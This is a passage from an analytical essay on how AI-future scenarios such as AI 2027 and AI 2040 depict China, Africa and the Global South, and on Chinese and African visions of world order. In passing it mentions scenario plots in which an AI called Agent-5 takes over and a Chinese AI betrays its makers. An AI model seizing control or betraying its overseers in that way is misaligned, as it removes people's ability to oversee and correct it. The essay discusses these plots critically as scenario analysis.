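Countries in the Global South also disagree about whom to work with, and some avoid choosing. In July 2025 the leaders of the BRICS group, which includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, called for the United Nations to play the central role in governing AI. Seven months later, during its own summit, India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals. India is large enough to work with both sides, but a smaller country such as Malawi may not have that option. A coalition like the one Abungu and colleagues want would have to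 stay united while the great powers offered its biggest members separate deals.

### Whether scenarios should follow the compute

The obvious defence of *AI 2027* and *AI 2040* is that they focus on the countries that have the chips, and that predicting Africa will become irrelevant doesn't mean approving of it. If American and Chinese companies are the only ones close to superintelligence, decisions in Washington and Beijing will matter far more than those in Brasília or Abuja. A forecast that gave each country space in proportion to its population would mislead readers about who has power.

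This is a good defence of how the scenarios explain who builds AI first, but a weaker defence of how they treat the settlements that follow. The deal in *AI 2040* needs a host for America's datacentres and the cooperation of most of the world, so the countries the scenario treats briefly could delay the deal or demand more in return. The location of compute may also change. The Carnegie Endowment calls the American lead fragile because electricity, permits and public patience are limited at home.

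The defence also doesn't cover claims about how everyone ends up. A scenario about the race can leave Africa out, but if it includes an end to poverty there, it needs a cause for that, just as it needs one for a treaty. *Why AI rivalry may actually make the world safer*, from the Institute for Security Studies, an African research institute, attempts this kind of analysis. In one of its scenarios, military spending and inequality increase, while Africa's income per person and its progress against poverty stagnate or reverse.

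## Chinese and other non-Western views of the future

Most of the best-known scenarios about AI and great-power rivalry come from the United States and Europe, although the Institute for Security Studies has its headquarters in South Africa. Who writes these futures, how they portray people elsewhere, and what futures those people imagine themselves are separate questions, because an American can give a Chinese leader believable motives and a Chinese novelist can leave a peace as unexplained as Stapledon did.

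### Who writes the scenarios

Five people wrote *AI 2027*: a former OpenAI researcher, a champion forecaster, the founder of an American policy centre, a Harvard student and a blogger. More than a hundred others commented on drafts. Kokotajlo and colleagues mention dozens of experts on AI governance and on technical research among these reviewers, but no specialists on China.

Scenario writers also learn from each other. The Centre for Future Generations drew on its own staff, some of whom had done foresight work for the European Union, and on an outside group of AI experts. It also sought informal feedback from existing projects, including *AI 2027*. Similar portrayals of China in two scenarios may therefore be weak evidence that either is right. The Future of Life Institute's contest was more international, but all its entrants worked under the institute's rules.

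Chinese co-authors might know more about how Beijing makes decisions, but they would face limits that Americans don't. Nobody in China could safely publish a story in which protests and a coup remove the Communist Party, so the futures that people publish there are an incomplete guide to what they think.

### How China appears in them

*AI 2027* has a chapter called "China Wakes Up", set in mid-2026. The General Secretary distrusts software companies and prefers manufacturing, but hawks in the party persuade him that he can't ignore the race to AGI. He nationalises AI research. Over the next year the best researchers merge into one group led by DeepCent, with a huge datacentre and secure housing at a nuclear power station. No company or local government resists, although Chinese technology firms compete fiercely.

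Here, a government "wakes up" when it comes to agree with Kokotajlo and colleagues about what matters most, so one that wanted AI mainly for its factories and hospitals would not count as awake.

AI 2027, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, gives the American side a president, advisers who disagree, a company called OpenBrain with a worried safety team, rivals who lobby for regulation, and voters, but gives the Chinese side only a leader, spies, hawks and doves. In August 2027 the hawks want to act against Taiwan, while the doves suggest trying harder to steal OpenBrain's model, perhaps by breaking into a datacentre. In the slowdown ending, the Chinese Communist Party succumbs to "wishful thinking" about a quick safety method, and a coup eventually removes it.

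Some of this has a factual basis. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing AI secrets while working with Chinese companies. *AI 2027* also gives China's leaders a sensible reason to negotiate. By August 2027 Chinese AI speeds up research tenfold and American AI twenty-five-fold, and new export controls will probably widen the gap. *AI 2040* strengthens the motive by adding a fear of losing control of AI. But both scenarios explain Beijing's choices mostly by its weakness and fears, and include much less about the kind of world its leaders want.

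In other scenarios, China's fate depends on decisions made in Washington. In the less favourable of Anthropic's two futures for 2028, American policymakers fail to tighten export controls, and Chinese companies then catch up.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story* includes an ending in which China wins. China turns Earth into something like a museum, lets other countries keep their land and takes 95% of the galaxies. Everyone else shares the remaining 5%, under rules that ban slavery and torture. China punishes some American generals only by giving them no galaxies. This China is gentler than the victors most authors imagine, but the rest of humanity still depends on what it chooses to give them.

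An older habit that scholars call techno-Orientalism may influence these portrayals. *Techno-Orientalism*, a collection edited by David Roh, Betsy Huang and Greta Niu (2015), examines how Western fiction and politics imagine Asians as either technologically backward or excessively technological. *AI 2027* contains some of both, since its China can't keep up without theft but can reorganise an entire industry in about a year. A pattern in films and novels doesn't prove that a forecast about Chinese spying is wrong, but it gives forecasters a reason to check whether a detail came from evidence or from habit.

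### A treaty that assumes a different kind of state

Treaty proposals can also misjudge China, though less dramatically. *A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, calls for a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful AI models. National regulators would enforce it with "adequate independence from political decision-making", and could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute people and dissolve companies.

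One critic concluded that this plan's regulators could not be independent in China's one-party state. Chinese regulators can be forceful. In 2020 they halted the payments company Ant Group's share sale days before it was due, but they had the leadership's backing and acted after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, had publicly criticised financial regulation. A regulator that depends on such backing may be unable to act against a company the leadership favours.

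Local officials are another difficulty, because their careers depend heavily on growth and investment. During a 2013–2017 national campaign against air pollution, local governments in Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect their industries. This changed only when Beijing sent its own inspection teams. Officials proud of their province's AI company might likewise delay an inspection or help alter a safety report.

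Companies could also cheat without any official's help. The critic imagines a laboratory that trains several models, each small enough to be legal, and then combines them into a much more capable one. The laboratory's internal review board approves the paperwork, and the regulator doesn't investigate further.

These examples matter for every plan that treats China as a single actor. *AI 2040* discusses the risk that Beijing will deliberately run a secret project. It would be harder to know how to respond if a provincial government hid a violation from both Beijing and the Americans, because threatening to destroy China's datacentres would punish a leadership that might be trying to comply. But Beijing should find AI developers much easier to watch than polluters, since only a few companies can train the most advanced models, while air pollution came from thousands of factories.

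The critic would ask for competence and transparency rather than independence. There is a precedent in China's civil nuclear industry, where international inspectors work with Chinese agencies that answer to party-led ministries. The party also has committees inside technology companies, which could help enforce a treaty if the leadership wanted it enforced. This approach would probably work better than an independent regulator that exists only on paper, but it would strengthen the party's control over the companies.

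### What Chinese readers saw of AI 2027

Chinese readers can open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though it describes the overthrow of their government. Many first learned of the scenario from an article by AI Era, a popular technology account on the messaging service WeChat. The article came out within a day of the original and soon appeared on the financial site Sina Finance and in The Paper, a state media outlet. Its timeline runs from the most expensive AI of 2025 to the takeover by Agent-5 and leaves out everything about China.

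Other writers found ways to keep more of the story. Liu Wei, who blogs about AGI, used a slang name for China and included the espionage and the Chinese AI's betrayal. A writer on the programming site Juejin called the scenario science fiction and described the theft, Taiwan and both endings, but the post had only 24 readers in its first two weeks. On Tencent News, Liu Pangpang kept the line about China waking up in 2026 and joked that it had surely done so already.

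Readers of *AI 2027* on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, were more critical. Many objected to China's role as the villain, and some suspected that the authors wanted to influence American policy. One took the forecast more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. The site's discussions eventually drew nearly 200,000 views.

AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers a larger sample of 61 mainland sources on four Western works: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* and Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. Coverage of *AI 2027* probably reached more than a million readers. Of the 61 sources, 85% took no position on what they reported.

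Only 43% mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four works. The share was 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for Amodei's essay. A prominent financial news site translated almost all of that essay but dropped the paragraph that names the Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment company's translation replaced the party's name with "large state entities".

Writers and editors probably made most of these cuts themselves. AI Frontiers points out that the originals are freely available and that some Chinese sources discuss the rivalry openly, which would be odd if the state had ordered the cuts. Editors may also think their readers care more about new technology than geopolitics.

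The study shows that warnings about AI escaping human control reach a large Chinese audience. It can't show how many readers believe them, since a neutral summary isn't an endorsement, and technology enthusiasts aren't typical of the public or the Politburo. AI Frontiers suggests that such commentary may reach officials, because Chinese regulators have absorbed foreign debates before. That is plausible, but the study doesn't link any of the four works to a policy. Because of the cuts, many readers also learned about the danger without learning what Western authors propose to do about China.

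### Disagreements within China

Asterisk's *China's Last Bus* cites Stanford University's 2026 AI Index Report, in which more than 85% of Chinese respondents thought AI did more good than harm, compared with less than 45% of Americans. But Asterisk warns that enthusiasm and fear can look the same from outside in a country that remembers the mass layoffs of the 1990s. People who hurry to learn the new tools may be excited by them or afraid of losing their jobs.

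In *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis*, Bob Chen, a venture capitalist and former economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, responds to a Western scenario of economic upheaval by arguing that China would escape most of it. He reasons that China is adopting AI more slowly, that more of its people work in manufacturing, and that much of its office work happens offline in ways peculiar to each firm. He adds, half-jokingly, that AI has little to replace at companies that never bought standard software.

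*AI 2040* lists unrest and lost jobs among Beijing's reasons for signing a treaty. If Chen is right, China would face those pressures later than America, and Chinese leaders would feel less urgency in 2029. His argument applies much less once robots can do factory work.

Some Chinese scientists are openly impatient with their country's enthusiasm for AI. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, complained in a speech that media stories and investment no longer match what AI can do. According to the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, he wants fewer celebratory headlines and more serious analysis. State media gave the speech little coverage.

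Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that export controls and American blacklists had replaced tariffs as the main grievance of Chinese participants at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. As a goodwill gesture, they most often asked Washington to take Chinese organisations off its blacklists, which they described as easy for America and highly symbolic for China. Chinese laboratories still wanted more advanced chips, but they had reorganised their work around the shortage. An author who needs a realistic opening demand for Chinese negotiators could use removal from the blacklists.

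### What Beijing says it wants

In August 2025, China's State Council published a plan for using AI throughout the economy. It sets adoption targets for AI agents and smart devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan focuses on widespread use and doesn't describe a race that one country wins.

China sets out its programme for the rest of the world in two main documents. The Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 asks countries to respect each other's sovereignty and to give developing countries a larger voice. It opposes exclusive blocs and the use of technological monopolies to disrupt AI supply chains. The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025, three days after the White House published its own AI Action Plan. Its thirteen points include digital infrastructure, shared data, common standards, safety testing, and help for poorer countries. It treats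 the United Nations as the main channel for this work.

On the same day, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with headquarters planned for Shanghai. It would promote joint innovation, narrow the gap between rich and poor countries, and coordinate rules and standards. A year later, it was among the main subjects of Asia Society's report from the Shanghai conference. Under the 2025 proposal, the organization would have no inspectors and no power to limit anyone's models, so it resembled a development body far more than the Consortium in *AI 2040*.

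These documents deal with consent better than most Western scenarios because they offer every government a seat. They don't say how countries would detect or punish cheating. Their emphasis on sovereignty could also conflict with a treaty that put American inspectors in Chinese datacentres. But China already accepts international inspectors at chemical plants and some nuclear sites, so its leaders make exceptions to sovereignty when they see a benefit.

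China's conduct matches its stated aims in some respects. Its companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download, and in 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China on helping poorer countries develop AI. China also backed the UN's scientific panel on AI.

Elsewhere, China's record is less consistent. It restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, although its Initiative opposes coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, it declined to join about sixty countries in endorsing a non-binding plan for the responsible use of military AI. China's domestic rules require generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values". China Media Project's *Guided Intelligence* warns that Chinese models can carry such controls abroad, which is hard to reconcile with a programme based on respect for other countries' sovereignty.

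The programme also serves the interests of China, which has reason to oppose exclusive groups because American-led ones exclude it. That doesn't make the principle wrong, and smaller countries may support it for their own reasons.

### World order in Chinese fiction and philosophy

*AI 2041* (2021) looks like a natural alternative to the American scenarios. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, wrote its essays on technology, and the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote its ten stories, set in places including Mumbai, Lagos, Seoul and Shanghai. In the Mumbai story, a family's insurance app raises its prices when the daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste. The app learned from the data that such a relationship would bring the family trouble, though nobody programmed it to discriminate.

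*AI 2041* gives people outside the United States and China much more attention than *AI 2027* does. But it barely discusses relations between the two powers, which have avoided a major war by 2041. Kai-Fu Lee, its co-author, knew the subject well, having helped to popularise the idea of a contest between them in *AI Superpowers* (2018). The omission is less serious because he doubts that AGI, the technology most likely to upset the balance, will exist by 2041.

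In Han Song's novel *2066: Red Star Over America* (2000), China already dominates the world when a young Go player travels to a declining United States. China's rise is mostly background to what he finds there, as an American victory would be in many Western stories.

In Liu Cixin's *The Dark Forest* (2008), the second novel in his trilogy about an alien invasion, a character works out why civilisations in space would attack each other on sight. Neither side can be sure that the other is peaceful, or that the other believes it to be peaceful. A weak civilisation might also make sudden technological progress and overtake a strong one. For both reasons, the safest course is to strike first. This is close to Fearon's commitment problem, except that distance rules out inspections.

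Peace comes when Luo Ji, the hero, threatens to reveal the location of the aliens' home planet to the rest of the galaxy, which would expose Earth too. In *Death's End* (2010), he hands the trigger to a kinder successor. The aliens attack within minutes because they correctly judge that she won't use it. Few works about AI treaties consider as carefully how a threat depends on the person who must carry it out.

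Liu says much less about rivalry between human states. Governments cooperate against the invasion through a council linked to the United Nations, but their preparations wreck the world economy, and more than half of humanity dies. Luo Ji wakes after nearly two centuries in hibernation and learns about the collapse and recovery from people who explain the new order to him, a method Bellamy used in 1888.

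The philosopher Zhao Tingyang offers a more deliberate design in *The Tianxia System* (2005) and later books, which revive the ancient Chinese idea of *tianxia*, or "all under heaven". He wants a world order in which no country counts as an outsider and states gain more from coexistence than from dominating each other. The goal is attractive, but Zhao says more about its principles than about how armed states would reach it. In *Chinese Visions of World Order* (2008), the political scientist William Callahan objects that the scheme could replace Western hegemony with a Chinese hierarchy. Amodei's entente raises the same suspicion in Beijing, that a proposed world order would favor the side proposing it.

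### AGI and the older promise of development

*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, collects studies of how different societies picture intelligent machines. Bing Song argues that Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist traditions don't place humans above the rest of nature as firmly as Western thought does, which may make a powerful machine less frightening. So Young Kim shows how South Korean officials fitted AI into their country's long effort to catch up with richer economies. Jason Edward Lewis describes Indigenous approaches to AI based on the duties people and machines might owe each other.

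Such studies can correct the assumption that everyone imagines AI as a servant that might rebel, but they are mostly about people and machines and seldom about how one state comes to trust another. Daoist texts are also a poor basis for predicting Beijing's negotiating position.

The Global Center on AI Governance, which runs the African Observatory on Responsible AI, sees visions of AGI as continuing an older story about progress, with superintelligence as the next stage. After the Second World War, President Truman described much of the world as underdeveloped and prescribed more production and modern science. In the Center's view, this turned many different societies into latecomers on a single path to Western industrial life. Later projects also brought computers and telephones to Africa as outside solutions for a continent that supposedly lacked technology of its own.

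The argument also concerns what counts as intelligence. In Zambia and elsewhere in Africa, people often use the word for wisdom, reliability and responsibility towards others as well as for skill at abstract problems. Researchers who gave language models psychological tests found that the models' answers most resembled those of people in rich Western countries. A machine that its makers judge more intelligent than any human could therefore still seem unintelligent to people in a Zambian village.

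The Global Center on AI Governance adds that Africans already work in the AI industry, as miners in Congo and data workers in Kenya, but mostly in its worst-paid and most harmful jobs. On this view, a promise to include Africa doesn't address the problem, which is the position Africans hold in the industry. This is a fair criticism of how *AI 2027* ends poverty, because poor people benefit from the new world but have no part in making it.

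The Center itself raises an obvious objection through the work of the scholar Sally Matthews. Many Africans want the comforts that development promises, and wanting clean water or a good hospital isn't a sign of colonised thinking. The argument is also better at explaining who benefits from a future than how great powers stop fighting over it. The article's own position is complicated too, since the Canadian and British governments fund the series in which it appeared.

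African storytellers have set the future in Africa. The Nigerian-American novelist Nnedi Okorafor uses the term *Africanfuturism* for science fiction that is rooted in Africa and not centred on the West. In her novel *Lagoon* (2014), aliens land off Lagos, so Nigerians are the first to deal with them.

Wanuri Kahiu's short film *Pumzi* (2009), which the Center recommends, takes place in an East African community that lives indoors and recycles all its water. A museum curator receives a sample of living soil, and a seed she plants in it sprouts. She escapes to plant the seedling outside, against the orders of the ruling council. An opening caption places the story 35 years after World War III, "The Water War". Kahiu doesn't say who fought it or how it ended.
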